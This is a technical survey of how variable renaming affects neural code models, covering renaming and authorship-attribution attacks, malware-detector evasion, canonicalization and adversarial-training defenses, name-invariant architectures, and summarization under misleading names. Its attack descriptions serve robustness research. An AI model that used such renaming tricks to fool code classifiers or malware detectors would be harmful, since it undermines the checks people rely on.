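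Research on images has found that robust models can be wrong in a way that an attacker can exploit. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an attack that changes what a picture of a digit shows while the model keeps its old answer. Against models with adversarial training or certified defenses, the attack could reduce the true accuracy to the level of random guessing. A correct renaming tool is safe from the direct equivalent, because it never gives two programs that behave differently the same canonical form. An answer can depend on more than behavior, however:

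```java
int getHeight() { return this.width; }
```

This is almost certainly a bug. But with both names replaced, the method is identical to a correct getter, so a name-free bug detector given only this method can't flag it without flagging every getter of the same form. If the detector misses the bug, it will miss it under every renaming.

The example also casts doubt on an assumption behind renaming attacks, that the correct answer stays the same when the names change. If someone renames the field to `height` throughout the class, the program behaves as before, but the method no longer looks wrong. Whether the bug is gone depends on what the field was meant to hold, and the names were the only evidence of that. The assumption is safe for questions about what the code computes, such as which number a function returns.

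Equivalent programs can also have different labels for reasons outside the code. Wang and colleagues imagine makers of file-compression tools agreeing to add a harmless pattern to their programs so that malware detectors stop confusing them with ransomware. The pattern separates the two well until ransomware developers copy it. Informative names are likewise reliable as long as nobody has a reason to fake them.

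### Why ideal adversarial training does no better

Adversarial training leaves the names in the code. At each step it searches for the change that most harms the current model, then trains the model on the changed program. Wang and colleagues prove that even ideal adversarial training gains nothing over canonicalization against an attacker who can change every name, so the model can't gain an advantage by learning to use accurate names and ignore misleading ones. Their theorem applies to any reversible relation, meaning one in which the attacker can undo every change. Renaming is reversible because the attacker can always restore the old names.

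The argument starts from a classifier g with the highest possible robust accuracy and looks at a single component:

1. Suppose g gives two different labels within the component. The attacker can get from any program there to any other, and so can always reach a program with a wrong label. The robust accuracy of g on this component is zero.
2. Replace all of g's labels in the component by one of them. The robust accuracy there can't fall below zero, so nothing is lost.
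3. After doing this for every component, the new classifier gives alpha-equivalent programs the same label and is at least as robustly accurate as g. A classifier that sees only canonical forms can give exactly the same answers.

So no classifier, with or without placeholders, can exceed 60% robust accuracy on the getters if the attacker may choose all the names. Adversarial training can reach higher clean accuracy than canonicalization, but only if renaming can change the model's predictions for some programs.

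The theorem compares the best classifiers that could exist, with unlimited data and a perfect search for harmful changes. In practice, the search is the main limitation. Wang and colleagues show that finding the worst change is PSPACE-hard for relations in general, which means that no efficient method is known. Renaming is a simpler relation, but an attacker with a vocabulary of 100,000 names can still rename five variables in about 10²⁵ ways. Training covers only the few of these that the search finds, whereas a normalizer handles all of them in one pass through the program.

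Giving the same label to every program an attacker can reach can lower robust accuracy when the attacker's changes can't be reversed. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker can turn program x into either z₁ or z₂ but can't turn those back. The programs z₁ and z₂ occur with probability 0.49 each and x with probability 0.02, and their labels differ. Giving all three the same label yields an accuracy of at most 0.49, while classifying z₁ and z₂ correctly and giving up on x yields a robust accuracy of 0.98. For this reason the later version, *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2022), merges only programs that the attacker can turn into each other. This restriction makes no difference for renaming, because every renaming can be undone.

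### When the attacker can change only some of the names

The proof needs an attacker who can get from any program in a component to any other. An attacker with a limited budget can't, and then removing the names may waste information that was safe to use. Take a method that stores a new width and returns the old one:

```java
int FUNC1(int width) {
    int oldWidth = this.widthPx;
    this.widthPx = width;
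    return oldWidth;
}
```

Suppose a method uses the names `width`, `oldWidth` and `widthPx`, and its correct name is `setWidth`. An otherwise identical method uses `height`, `oldHeight` and `heightPx`, and its correct name is `setHeight`. The data contains the two in a ratio of 60 to 40. Each of the three names in a method reveals the label. If an attacker may change only one name, say `widthPx` to `heightPx`, the other two still indicate `setWidth`. A classifier that takes a majority vote over the names is right every time, even then.

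| Names the attacker may change | Robust accuracy of the vote | Best robust accuracy without names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 1 | 100% | 60% |
| 2 or 3 | 0% | 60% |

An attacker who can change only one name per method can't turn the two methods into the same program, so a classifier can still tell them apart. In general, a vote over n fully reliable names withstands k changes if n is greater than 2k.

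Real names are less reliable, and the vote's robust accuracy falls quickly as reliability drops. Suppose each of the three names independently points to the right label with probability p, and otherwise to the wrong one. The vote is still correct after one malicious change only if all three names were originally right, so its robust accuracy is p³. This is about 73% at p = 0.9, which is still above the 60% of the model without names, but it falls below that to about 51% at p = 0.8. The two are equal at p ≈ 0.84.

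Existing models don't necessarily rely on names this evenly. Yefet and colleagues overturned most of code2vec's correct predictions by renaming only one variable per method. To benefit from a limit on how many names an attacker can change, a model must be designed so that its predictions depend on several names rather than one.

Randomized voting is one such design. For images, Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide a random selection of the pixels, classify what remains, and repeat this many times, counting each result as a vote. A pixel an attacker changes can affect only the votes in which it is visible. If the winning label has a large enough lead, no change to a given number of pixels can overturn it. On handwritten digits, the method guaranteed the median image against changes to any 8 pixels, compared with 4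 for a method from the same year that added random noise.

Versions for code count renamed identifiers instead of changed pixels. CodeDenoise, from *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (2023), renames identifiers at random to estimate whether a model has misjudged a program, and measures the size of a change by the number of identifiers renamed. ENBECOME, from *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models for Intelligent Code Understanding* (2026), makes many copies of a program, alters a random 90% of the identifiers in each, and takes a vote over the model's predictions. It then reports a certified radius, the amount of change up to which the vote's result is guaranteed to hold.

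Whether a budget is realistic depends on the attacker. Someone who submits a complete file chooses every name in it, so the theorem applies in full. A contributor who can edit only one function of a large project, or whose changes must pass review, may be limited to a few names.

### Experiments on authorship and malware

Wang and colleagues tested normalize-and-predict on authorship attribution, the task of identifying who wrote a program from its style. They defended against an attack from *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019). The attack rewrites a program step by step without changing what it does, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. It uses a tree search to find a sequence of changes that misleads the model. Among 204 programmers, it lowered the accuracy of two attribution methods from over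 88% to 1%.

The defense used the same 1,632 C++ files, in which 204 programmers solve the same eight contest problems. The models trained on seven problems and had to identify who wrote each solution to the eighth, with results averaged over all eight choices of the held-out problem. The normalizer handles 35 of the attack's 42 possible changes. It counts certain features, such as `for` loops and C-style output commands, and applies changes that reduce the total until no remaining change does. Each step lowers a whole number that can't go below zero, so the procedure always ends. The result is only an approximate canonical form, because two equivalent programs may end in different forms.

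The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of three recurrent networks: one with normalization, one with adversarial training, and one with no defense. The first is the stronger of the two normalized models. The last row comes from the 2022 version of the work, in which the attacker took the normalizer into account when searching.

| Test | Normalized | Adversarially trained | Undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
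| No attack | 78.7 | 76.7 | 88.4 |
| All 42 changes | 71.5 | 25.1 | 0.9 |
| All 42 changes, search run on normalized code | 49.9 | 25.2 | 0.9 |

Under the ordinary attack, the model with normalization scored over 70 points higher than the undefended model and over 45 points higher than the one with adversarial training. On unaltered programs, normalization lowered the model's score by almost 10 points, and that of a random forest, the other model in the study, by 14. When the attacker took the normalizer into account, the lead under attack shrank to 49 points over the undefended model and about 25 over adversarial training. Wang and colleagues explain that the attacker's search then mostly used the seven changes that the normalizer does not normalize.

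Normalizing the dataset took less than 12 hours, while adversarial training took more than 20 days on the same 72-core machine, even with shortcuts. The researchers started from an already trained model, generated new attacks only once per pass through the data, and, according to their appendix, cut the search depth from 25 to 5 and the trial runs at each point from 50 to 10. The resulting model was right about 60% of the time against this weakened attack and 25% of the time against the full one. The comparison therefore shows what adversarial training could achieve with a practical amount of computation, which is well short of the ideal version in the theorem.

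None of these numbers are evidence for anonymization, because the seven changes left unnormalized include renaming functions and variables. The attack can copy another programmer's naming habits, and Wang and colleagues write that they did not normalize this change because it "can significantly obscure the ground truth". Two contestants may well solve a problem with nearly the same loops and differ mainly in the names they choose, so names help identify an author. Replacing them would have closed one of the gaps that the informed attacker used, but it would also have lowered clean accuracy by an amount the experiment didn't measure.

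The 2022 version adds a test on malware detection that is closer to renaming. The detector's only input is which of 22,761 system functions a Windows program calls. Many of these functions are interchangeable, such as copies of `memcpy` from different libraries, so an attacker can replace one with another and back again. Wang and colleagues merged each of nearly 2,000 groups of equivalent functions into a single feature. The relation also lets the attacker add useless calls but not remove them, so the researchers used adversarial training against these additions. Under attack, the detector with both defenses missed 5.5% of the malware, up from 5.0% without an attack. The detector with only adversarial training missed 27.9% under attack, and the undefended detector missed all of it. Using both defenses raised the share of harmless programs flagged as malware from 10.0% to 11.9%.

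A code model could combine the two methods in the same way, using placeholders for names and adversarial training against inserted dead code. But the small accuracy loss in the malware test doesn't carry over. Merging two copies of `memcpy` discards little because they mean the same thing, whereas replacing `width` and `height` with placeholders discards the difference in their meanings.

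## Can a neural network be built so that names cannot affect it?

A network can also be designed to be invariant to renaming by construction. It receives the program with its names in place but can use them only to tell one variable from another. A tool still has to resolve the scopes and mark which names the programmer was free to choose.

### Outputs that contain names

A bug detector should give the tax function the same verdict whether the running sum has the name `total` or `c`. If M is the model and f a consistent renaming, the requirement is

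M(f(P)) = M(P)

A code-completion model needs something different. Suppose it has to supply the next name after `return round(`. With the original names the right answer is `total`, and in the renamed version it is `c`, so a model that gives the same text both times must be wrong once. It needs equivariance, where renaming the input renames the output in the same way:

M(f(P)) = f(M(P))

Any model that writes code needs this second property, whether it generates, translates or repairs functions. Some repair models get it by outputting a position instead of a name. An output such as "copy the name at position 14" stays the same after renaming and copies the new name into the repaired code.

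Placeholders can also provide equivariance if the tool keeps a list of the old names, runs the model on the numbered text, and puts the old names back into the answer. But the network usually stores a separate vector for each placeholder, so it must learn from examples that `VAR7` behaves like `VAR3`. If no training program had more than 50 variables, it has no trained vector for `VAR51`. The architectures below avoid these problems by using the same weights for every variable.

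### Vectors built from a variable's uses

Recurrent networks process a program one element at a time and update a running summary called the hidden state. They normally look up one fixed vector, called a static embedding, for each name. In *On the Embeddings of Variables in Recurrent Neural Networks for Source Code*, Chirkova (2021) replaced the static embedding with a dynamic embedding, a vector that changes every time the variable occurs.

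The input is the syntax tree, flattened into a sequence. Each element has a type t, such as "a name that the program reads here", and a value v, such as the name itself. At step i the network makes two updates:

hᵢ = LSTM_main(e(vᵢ), tᵢ; hᵢ₋₁)

e_new(vᵢ) = LSTM_dyn(hᵢ₋₁, tᵢ; e(vᵢ))

Here h is the hidden state and e(v) is the current vector for v. An LSTM is a standard recurrent unit that combines new input with a stored state, which is written after the semicolon. The first line updates the summary of the program, and the second updates the vector of the variable that has just occurred, while all other variables keep their vectors. In the tax function, the vector for `total` changes at `total = 0`, twice in the loop and once at the `return`, so by the end it can encode that this variable started at a constant and then grew.

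Whether names matter depends on the starting vectors. If every variable starts with the same vector, renaming can't affect the network, which we can show by induction. Before the first step, all variables have the same vector in both the original and renamed programs. If the hidden state and each variable's vector match after step i − 1, both LSTMs get the same inputs at step i, because the types don't depend on names, so the hidden state and vectors also match after step i. The network uses a name only to find the right vector to update, much as the Python interpreter uses a name to find a variable's value.

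For code completion, the model scores each candidate variable by multiplying the variable's current vector by a vector computed from the hidden states. A variable keeps its score when it is renamed, which makes the output equivariant.

Chirkova tested the method on Python and JavaScript files from GitHub, after removing duplicates and keeping each project's files out of either the training or the test set. The two tasks were code completion, where the model predicts the next value in the tree, and variable misuse, where it finds a misplaced variable and points to the right one. The table gives accuracy in percent. The completion results are for the variant that can also copy a value from an earlier position.

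| Vectors | Names | Completion, Python | Completion, JavaScript | Misuse, Python | Misuse, JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | hidden | 60.28 | 57.67 | 25.17 | 13.16 |
| Dynamic | hidden | 66.90 | 62.85 | 63.64 | 53.53 |
| Static | visible | 64.69 | 65.05 | 54.78 | 35.06 |
| Dynamic | visible | 68.61 | 65.67 | 68.59 | 53.74 |

With dynamic vectors, the network without names beat the ordinary network with names in three of the four columns. The difference between the two dynamic rows is a fairer measure of how much names help. It is about 2 to 3 points for completion, 5 points for Python bugs and almost nothing for JavaScript bugs. The most accurate version, in the last row, starts each variable from a learned vector for its name, so renaming can still affect it.

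The completion figures need careful reading because about half of the values to predict are empty (many tree nodes have no value), and all the models do similarly well on those. On Python, the name-free dynamic model did better than the ordinary model on rare values (27% against 11%) and slightly worse on the thousand most frequent (53% against 57%). On JavaScript, the ordinary model was ahead by 10 points on frequent values, as projects share many stock snippets that a model with names can recall.

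Chirkova also hid values that a renaming attacker couldn't change. The anonymized data replaced every value in the tree, including constants and library names such as `torch` and `zeros`, so a network that kept the external names might lose less accuracy. Chirkova gave the static network with hidden names a hard version of the task, drawing each program's placeholders at random from a pool of 1,000. Numbering the placeholders in order of appearance might have narrowed the 38-point gap on Python bugs, but the experiment didn't include it.

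Graph networks can achieve the same invariance by merging all uses of a variable into one node and giving every variable node the same starting vector. Each node then collects information from the parts of the program connected to it, and renaming variables does not change the graph. The GGNN that Rabin and colleagues tested evidently still used the names, since renaming a variable often changed its predictions.

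### Random vectors with a shared part

Most current models are Transformers, which process all positions at once and so have no step-by-step update to modify. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol, 2025) keeps the Transformer and changes its table of vectors. The paper works with logic formulas, whose symbols a, b and c are as interchangeable as the variables of a program.

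Each symbol's vector has two parts. The first is learned, is identical for all symbols, and marks them as variables. The second is random and only distinguishes the symbols from one another. One option is to fill each position of the random part with 1 or −1, so five positions can distinguish 2⁵ = 32 symbols. Operators and other fixed tokens have a learned first part and zeros in the second. During training, the method draws new random parts at every pass, so the network can't learn a meaning for any particular pattern. The model also uses the same vectors to score possible outputs, which lets it write a symbol that never occurred in training.

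The two parts must have comparable lengths. Without the step that scales them, accuracy on a test with larger formulas fell from 90.76% to 29.53% in one task and from 77.70% to 14.12% in the other.

This design encourages invariance but does not guarantee it. Renaming the symbols in a formula gives them different random patterns. The network was trained on a great many such patterns, but nothing forces it to treat them all alike.

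### Alpha-covariance

To measure how close a model comes, Işık and colleagues introduced alpha-covariance. The test takes one input and produces n alpha-equivalent versions of it. The model answers each one, and the evaluator translates every answer back into the original names. If u different answers remain, then

alpha-covariance = 1 − (u − 1) / (n − 1)

A model that always gives the same answer up to renaming scores 1. One that gives a new answer every time scores 0.

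Take the formula "a or b", and let the model choose truth values that make it true. It may leave a symbol open if the value doesn't matter, so "a is true" is a complete answer. With three letters available, the formula has 3 · 2 = 6 versions. Suppose the model always sets the alphabetically first letter to true:

| Version | Answer | Translated back |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | a is true | a is true |
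| a or c | a is true | a is true |
| b or a | a is true | b is true |
| b or c | b is true | a is true |
| c or a | a is true | b is true |
| c or b | b is true | b is true |

Two different answers remain, so alpha-covariance is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The score is below 1 because the model relies on the alphabet and so is not equivariant, but all six answers are correct. With only the letters a and b available, there are two versions and two answers, so the same model scores 0. A model that always answered "the first symbol is false" would score 1 but never solve the formula.

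Alpha-covariance therefore can't be read as an accuracy, or its complement as an error rate. It also depends on how many versions the evaluator tries. Because it counts only distinct answers, a single differing answer lowers the score as much as an even split between two answers.

In one of the two logic tasks, the random vectors scored between 97% and 99% on formulas with at most five symbols. A simpler method, giving the symbols in each training formula random names, scored about 99%. Random vectors did slightly better than random renaming on formulas with up to ten symbols after training on at most five. With ten symbols, they scored 28.34%, against 25.57% for random renaming, and neither model was close to invariant.

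### A Transformer with one stream per symbol

Ankner, Renda and Carbin were the first to make a Transformer exactly invariant to renaming, in *Renamer*, a 2023 workshop paper. They found that ordinary Transformers don't become invariant even when trained on tasks whose answers never depend on names. On a CPU simulation task, their invariant architecture reduced error by between 24.79% and 52.8% compared with an ordinary Transformer. Renda (2024), in *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs*, places Renamer among networks that learn to imitate a program from its inputs and outputs. If the program ignores variable names in its input, it makes sense to build the network to ignore them too. *Renamer* did not address inputs with more symbols than the training data contained, which the Symbol-Invariant Transformer in *Names Don't Matter* aims to handle.

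The Symbol-Invariant Transformer processes several copies of the input in parallel, one for each interchangeable symbol. In the copy, or stream, for a given symbol, one learned vector marks that symbol and another marks all the other symbols. Operators and other fixed tokens keep their usual vectors. Applied to the line `total = total + price`, this would give two streams:

| Stream for | Contents |
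|---|---|
| `total` | `THIS = THIS + OTHER` |
| `price` | `OTHER = OTHER + THIS` |

A single stream does not always show whether two identifiers are the same. For example, `c = a + b` and `c = a + a` both give `THIS = OTHER + OTHER` as the stream for `c`. The stream for `a` distinguishes them, since it contains `THIS + OTHER` in the first case and `THIS + THIS` in the second. The network therefore has to combine the streams.

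It does so with attention, the operation by which a Transformer updates the vector at one position using a weighted average of vectors at other positions. Each layer of the part that reads the input works as follows:

1. Every stream applies attention to its own positions. All streams use the same weights.
2. The layer builds a fused view by averaging the streams' vectors at each position. Where a symbol stands, it uses the vector from that symbol's own stream instead of the average.
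3. Every stream applies attention to the fused view, which brings in information about how the other symbols relate to each other.
4. Every stream passes its vectors through the same small network, position by position.

A second part, the decoder, writes the output one token at a time. It also has a stream for each symbol, and each stream normally attends to the matching input stream. To choose the next token, the model averages the streams' scores for each fixed token and takes each symbol's score from that symbol's own stream.

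### Why renaming only reorders the streams

The proof follows a renaming f through the network:

1. Suppose f turns `total` into `c` and `price` into `d`. The stream for `c` is now `THIS = THIS + OTHER`, exactly what the stream for `total` was before. The streams have the same contents as before and only their order has changed.
2. Operations within a stream use the same weights everywhere, so a stream produces the same result wherever it stands in the order.
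3. The fused view stays the same. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, and at the position of a symbol the layer still uses that symbol's own stream, which has moved along with its new name.
4. The scores of fixed tokens are averages over the streams, so they don't change. The score that belonged to `total` now belongs to `c`.

The model therefore chooses the same fixed tokens as before and the renamed versions of the same symbols. The same argument applies to each later token, because the output so far has been renamed in the same way. The result is M(f(x)) = f(M(x)), which is equivariance, although the paper calls its theorem an invariance theorem. The proof holds for any weights. The only gap is rounding error in addition, which can change the last digits of a score when the streams are in a different order. This would matter only in a near tie.

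### Results on logic formulas

*Names Don't Matter* reports experiments on two tasks. The first, used in the worked example, is to find truth values that satisfy a formula. The second uses linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe how things change over time, for example "b holds at the second step, and a holds until c does". The model must write a sequence of steps that satisfies the formula. In both tasks a program checks the answer, so any valid solution counts.

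To test reliance on names, the researchers renamed the symbols in the training data so that they always first appeared in the same order in the reference solutions. They then used the ordinary test set, whose symbols couldn't be renamed the same way because the order comes from the solutions that the model is supposed to find. In another test, they kept the original names and trained on 80,000 formulas instead of 800,000. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and, after the slash, alpha-covariance with five symbols, also in percent.

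| Training data | Model | Truth values | Temporal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.62 / 76.02 | 98.23 / 91.80 |
| Fixed order | Ordinary | 41.57 / 10.65 | 34.13 / 40.91 |
| Fixed order | Random renaming | 93.85 / 93.23 | 97.96 / 98.86 |
| Fixed order | Random vectors | 93.25 / 92.98 | 95.94 / 98.29 |
| Fixed order | Symbol-invariant | 98.03 / 100 | 98.24 / 100 |
| One tenth | Ordinary | 63.26 / 53.31 | 87.47 / 85.64 |
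| One tenth | Random renaming | 57.48 / 95.06 | 89.50 / 97.82 |
| One tenth | Random vectors | 55.23 / 90.18 | 87.32 / 94.34 |
| One tenth | Symbol-invariant | 70.43 / 100 | 93.46 / 100 |

Most of the gain from 41.57% to 98.03% doesn't require a new architecture. Randomly renaming the symbols during training brings the ordinary Transformer to 93.85%. The new architecture adds the last four points and the guarantee. It also beats the ordinary model trained on the original data by more than two points.

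The evidence for the design is stronger in the results with one tenth of the data. In the truth-value task, random renaming made the model far more consistent but reduced its accuracy by almost 6 points compared with no renaming. Having to learn from only a few examples that names are interchangeable may lower accuracy. The symbol-invariant model doesn't have to learn this, and it was 7 points more accurate than the ordinary model.

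It also handled more symbols than it had been trained on. On a truth-value test with up to ten symbols and longer formulas, the best version scored 95.05% after training on at most five symbols. Işık and colleagues had reported 77.70% for random vectors. In temporal logic, all the methods had similar accuracy on the larger formulas. The researchers attribute this to the main difficulty of the task being reasoning about time rather than about how the symbols relate.

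Invariance alone doesn't make a network accurate. The invariance proof also covers a variant, built for comparison, in which all the decoder's streams attended to the fused view of the input instead of each to its own stream. This change cut accuracy on the larger truth-value formulas from 95.05% to 28.51%, because a decoder stream then had no information about which input symbol it represented.

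### GPT-5.2 on the same formulas

GPT-5.2 solved 99.73% of the truth-value formulas, more than any of the specialized models. Its alpha-covariance was 42.97% with three symbols, 29.87% with four and 1.03% with five. Five symbols allow 120 renamings, so 1.03% corresponds to roughly 119 different answers to 120 versions of the same formula.

This doesn't prove that the model is wrong once the names change, because a model that picks a different valid answer each time would score close to zero without making a mistake. Only 25.60% of GPT-5.2's answers matched the reference solution exactly, even though nearly all were correct, so most formulas evidently have several valid answers. For example, "a or b" has five if partial answers count.

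The two figures also come from different settings. GPT-5.2's accuracy was measured on 3,000 formulas with a medium amount of reasoning. To save money, the researchers measured alpha-covariance, which doesn't check whether answers are right, with reasoning turned off and 100 samples. Neither figure measures how accurate the model was on the renamed versions. In temporal logic, the model was less accurate (86.83%) but far more consistent, with an alpha-covariance of 77.56% at five symbols.

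### From formulas to programs

*Names Don't Matter* does not test the Symbol-Invariant Transformer on programs. Its logic tests use at most ten symbols. A copying task used strings with up to 20 different characters in training and more in testing, but every method solved it perfectly, so it doesn't show which is better. The networks are also tiny, with under 3 million parameters.

One obstacle is how much time and memory the streams require. Attention over an input of length L takes time proportional to L², so with S streams the time is proportional to S · L². This is manageable for ten symbols. The average time per formula rose from 3.38 to 5.13 milliseconds, and in temporal logic, going from five symbols to ten roughly doubled memory use, from 1.9 to 3.9 gigabytes. Real programs can have hundreds of local variables, and the researchers consider the time and memory requirements prohibitive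 at that scale. Dropping some of the streams would help, but the rule for choosing them must not depend on names. A rule based on how often a symbol occurs might preserve the guarantee.

The model can't invent names, which is a harder problem for writing code. Its streams come from the symbols in the input, so it can output only those symbols. This did no harm in the logic tasks, where every solution uses only the formula's symbols, but most new code declares new variables.

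This problem follows from the definition of equivariance, so no arrangement of streams would remove it entirely. Suppose neither `x` nor `y` occurs in program P, and f swaps the two. Then f(P) = P, so an equivariant model must satisfy M(P) = f(M(P)). Its output must stay the same when `x` and `y` are swapped, which rules out introducing `x` alone. A deterministic model that is exactly equivariant therefore can't select one unused name over another. It could output a neutral marker for "new variable" and leave the choice of name to a fixed rule, which would make the results the same up to renaming. The proposed extension, a reserve of streams for fresh symbols, takes a similar approach.

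Developers who want to keep an ordinary trained Transformer can convert it by using its vector for one symbol as the mark for `THIS` and its vector for another as the mark for `OTHER`, then training it a little further. The simplest conversion has no fused view. In the truth-value task, the ordinary model's accuracy was 95.57% before conversion and 90.55% after conversion and five further passes through the data. In temporal logic, accuracy fell from 97.96% to 95.12%. These are moderate losses for an exact guarantee, but these models already had one vector per symbol. A large language model splits `tax_rate` into fragments that also occur in comments, strings and other names, so it has no single vector for the name that a conversion could reuse.

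## How much does code summarization depend on informative names?

Code summarization means describing a piece of code in a sentence, as programmers do in the comment above a function. A good summary of the tax function would be "computes the total price including tax". Summarization is the task most likely to suffer when names are removed, because a summary has to state what the code is for, and in the tax function only the names reveal that. Scores fall in almost every test, but it is harder to tell how much worse the summaries become, because the usual scores count words that match the programmer's comment, and those comments often repeat words from the names.

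### How a summary gets its score

Researchers compare the model's summary with a reference, usually the programmer's own comment. ROUGE-L, a common score, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that series has L words and the texts have m and n words, the score is 2L/(m + n), here in percent. These are the scores of three possible summaries of the tax function against the reference "computes the total price including tax":

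| Summary | Words in common | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| computes the total price with tax | computes, the, total, price, tax | 83 |
| calculates what the customer owes after tax | the, tax | 31 |
| sums a list and scales the result | the | 15 |

The summary about the customer is as accurate as the one above it but scores less than half as high. A model given `total_price` is likely to use the words "total" and "price", while a model given a placeholder has to choose its words without that cue. Removing names can therefore lower a summary's score even when the summary is still accurate.

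BLEU-4, the other common score, counts how many runs of one to four words in the summary also occur in the reference, and it penalizes short summaries. Its implementations differ, so BLEU scores from different studies are not comparable. The score can also be harsh. Al-Kaswan, Sawant and colleagues (2023) report in *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries* that the summary "Enable or Disable the Simd Channel" scored zero against the reference "Toggle usage of SIMD instructions". They looked at 25 low-scoring summaries and judged that about 11 were close to the reference in meaning.

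Haldar and Hockenmaier (2024), in *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, calculated what share of the word fragments in each reference comment also occurred in the function it described, using Python functions from GitHub. BLEU scores rose with this share, though less strongly for the language model Llama 2 than for CodeT5. When the comment shared almost no fragments with the function, half of the summaries scored zero.

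A lower score without names can therefore have three explanations:

- Only the names recorded what the code was for, so no model could recover it.
- The code still shows its purpose, but the model learned from code with descriptive names and handles placeholders badly.
- The summary is as good as before but has fewer words in common with the reference.

A developer considering placeholders needs to know which of these applies. Training on placeholders can help with unfamiliar text, and a user loses nothing when a summary differs only in wording.

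### The same programs under four sets of names

For Face/Off, their renaming test, Shen and colleagues took 600 functions with their comments from CodeSearchNet, a collection of open-source code. They prepared four versions of each, leaving external names alone:

- the original names;
- similar names, chosen using CodeBERT's vectors;
- placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`;
- misleading names from another, randomly chosen function, matched by kind of identifier and order of appearance.

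Four larger models received an instruction and two worked examples. The researchers fine-tuned four smaller models, listed last in the table, on code with its original names. The scores are ROUGE-L.

| Model | Original | Placeholders | Misleading | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 18.75 | 14.97 | 12.76 | 14.08 |
| Llama 3 70B | 17.82 | 15.28 | 13.71 | 15.48 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 19.92 | 15.94 | 14.55 | 17.34 |
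| GPT-4o-mini | 17.81 | 14.44 | 13.73 | 15.33 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 22.22 | 13.63 | 12.31 | 15.88 |
| CodeBERT | 19.50 | 13.75 | 9.84 | 13.24 |
| CodeT5 | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 | 16.98 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 20.06 | 12.98 | 9.66 | 15.87 |

Replacing names with placeholders lowers the larger models' scores by 14% to 20% and the smaller models' scores by 26% to 39%. Misleading names lower every model's score further, by up to about half for the smaller models. The small CodeT5 has the highest score on the original code, probably because it learned the style of these comments during fine-tuning, so the absolute scores are a poor measure of how useful the summaries are. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

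Misleading names also shift summaries toward describing the functions the names came from. Shen and colleagues compared the summaries of misleadingly named functions with the comments of the functions that had supplied the names. The summaries were more similar to those comments than to random ones, but they were still closer to the correct comments.

The function's name matters most. When the researchers replaced one identifier at a time, the average score was 16.78 after replacing the function's name, 18.49 after replacing a parameter and 19.03 after replacing a local variable. The function's name occurred only 1.1 times on average, compared with 3.3 times for a parameter. External names help too. Moving them into an added line at the top lowered scores by a further 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with similarly padded code, and hiding them completely might lower them more.

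The drop in the table may partly reflect how ROUGE-L counts shared words. The comments hardly ever contain the function's exact name, but they can still share words with it, such as "total" and "price". In a further test on GPT-3.5, Shen and colleagues put all the tokens of each program, including the names, in random order, which destroyed the program's logic. The summaries scored 15.04, about the same as the 14.97 for intact programs with placeholders. A model can evidently get a good part of its ROUGE-L score from the topic words alone, so the drop can't be read as a loss of understanding.

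### Recognizing the right description

In another Face/Off task, the model gets a function and a description and has to predict whether they match. Half of the pairs have the correct description and half have a random one. In a variant, the model must choose between the correct description and that of the function that supplied the misleading names. Each cell gives the percent accuracy on the yes-or-no question, then on the variant.

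| Model | Original | Placeholders | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 93.96 / 98.63 | 87.56 / 98.63 | 70.61 / 73.27 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.52 / 98.98 | 85.26 / 98.63 | 73.08 / 78.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.26 / 98.98 | 79.73 / 98.98 | 67.89 / 76.11 |

Replacing names with placeholders barely changed how well these three models chose between two descriptions, but misleading names lowered their accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points. The accuracy of GPT-3.5, a weaker model, fell from 92.84% to 81.35% with placeholders and to 52.39% with misleading names, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

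On the yes-or-no question, placeholders lowered the three models' accuracy by 5 to 9 points, almost entirely because the models rejected more correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 76.51% of the correct descriptions with the original names and 59.45% with placeholders, and it accepted no wrong descriptions in either case. Without familiar words in the code, the models seem to apply a stricter threshold for accepting a description, even though they can tell which of two fits better. Misleading names also caused the opposite error, with Llama 3 accepting 18% of the wrong descriptions, compared with none under the original names. GPT-3.5 did best with original names, worse with placeholders and worst with misleading names in all four prompt formats tested.

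The choice test is evidence that the stronger models can understand some code with placeholders. But choosing a summary is much easier than writing one. A model can tell that a loop that adds up numbers fits "computes the total price including tax" better than "opens a network connection" without knowing that the numbers are prices.

Comparing the two tasks also hints at how much ROUGE-L depends on exact words. A similar name should preserve most of the meaning while changing the word. On the yes-or-no question, similar names lower Llama 3's score about a third as much as placeholders do, but in summarization they lower it over nine tenths as much. The pattern is weaker for GPT-4o-mini and absent for DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

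### Summaries judged by meaning

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, had GPT-4o grade each summary from 1 to 5 instead of counting matching words, then converted the grades to a scale of 0 to 100. To show that a summary with different wording can deserve full marks, the grading prompt pairs "Parses a JSON string into a Python dictionary" with "Converts JSON text into a dict object".

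They used four ways of renaming:

- placeholders that show the role of each name, such as `class1`, `method1` and `var1`;
- strings of characters that look alike, such as `11111111`;
- terms from an unrelated field, such as `adrenaline_fd`;
- misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers.

The programs came from two benchmarks. ClassEval contains Python classes of the kind found in ordinary software, and LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming-contest problems. For ClassEval, the models summarized both the whole class and each of its methods. Each cell gives the score with the original names, then the score after renaming.

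| Model | ClassEval, method | ClassEval, class | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.9 / 44.6 | 87.3 / 58.7 | 73.4 / 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 55.9 / 49.6 | 87.2 / 72.1 | 87.7 / 82.1 |
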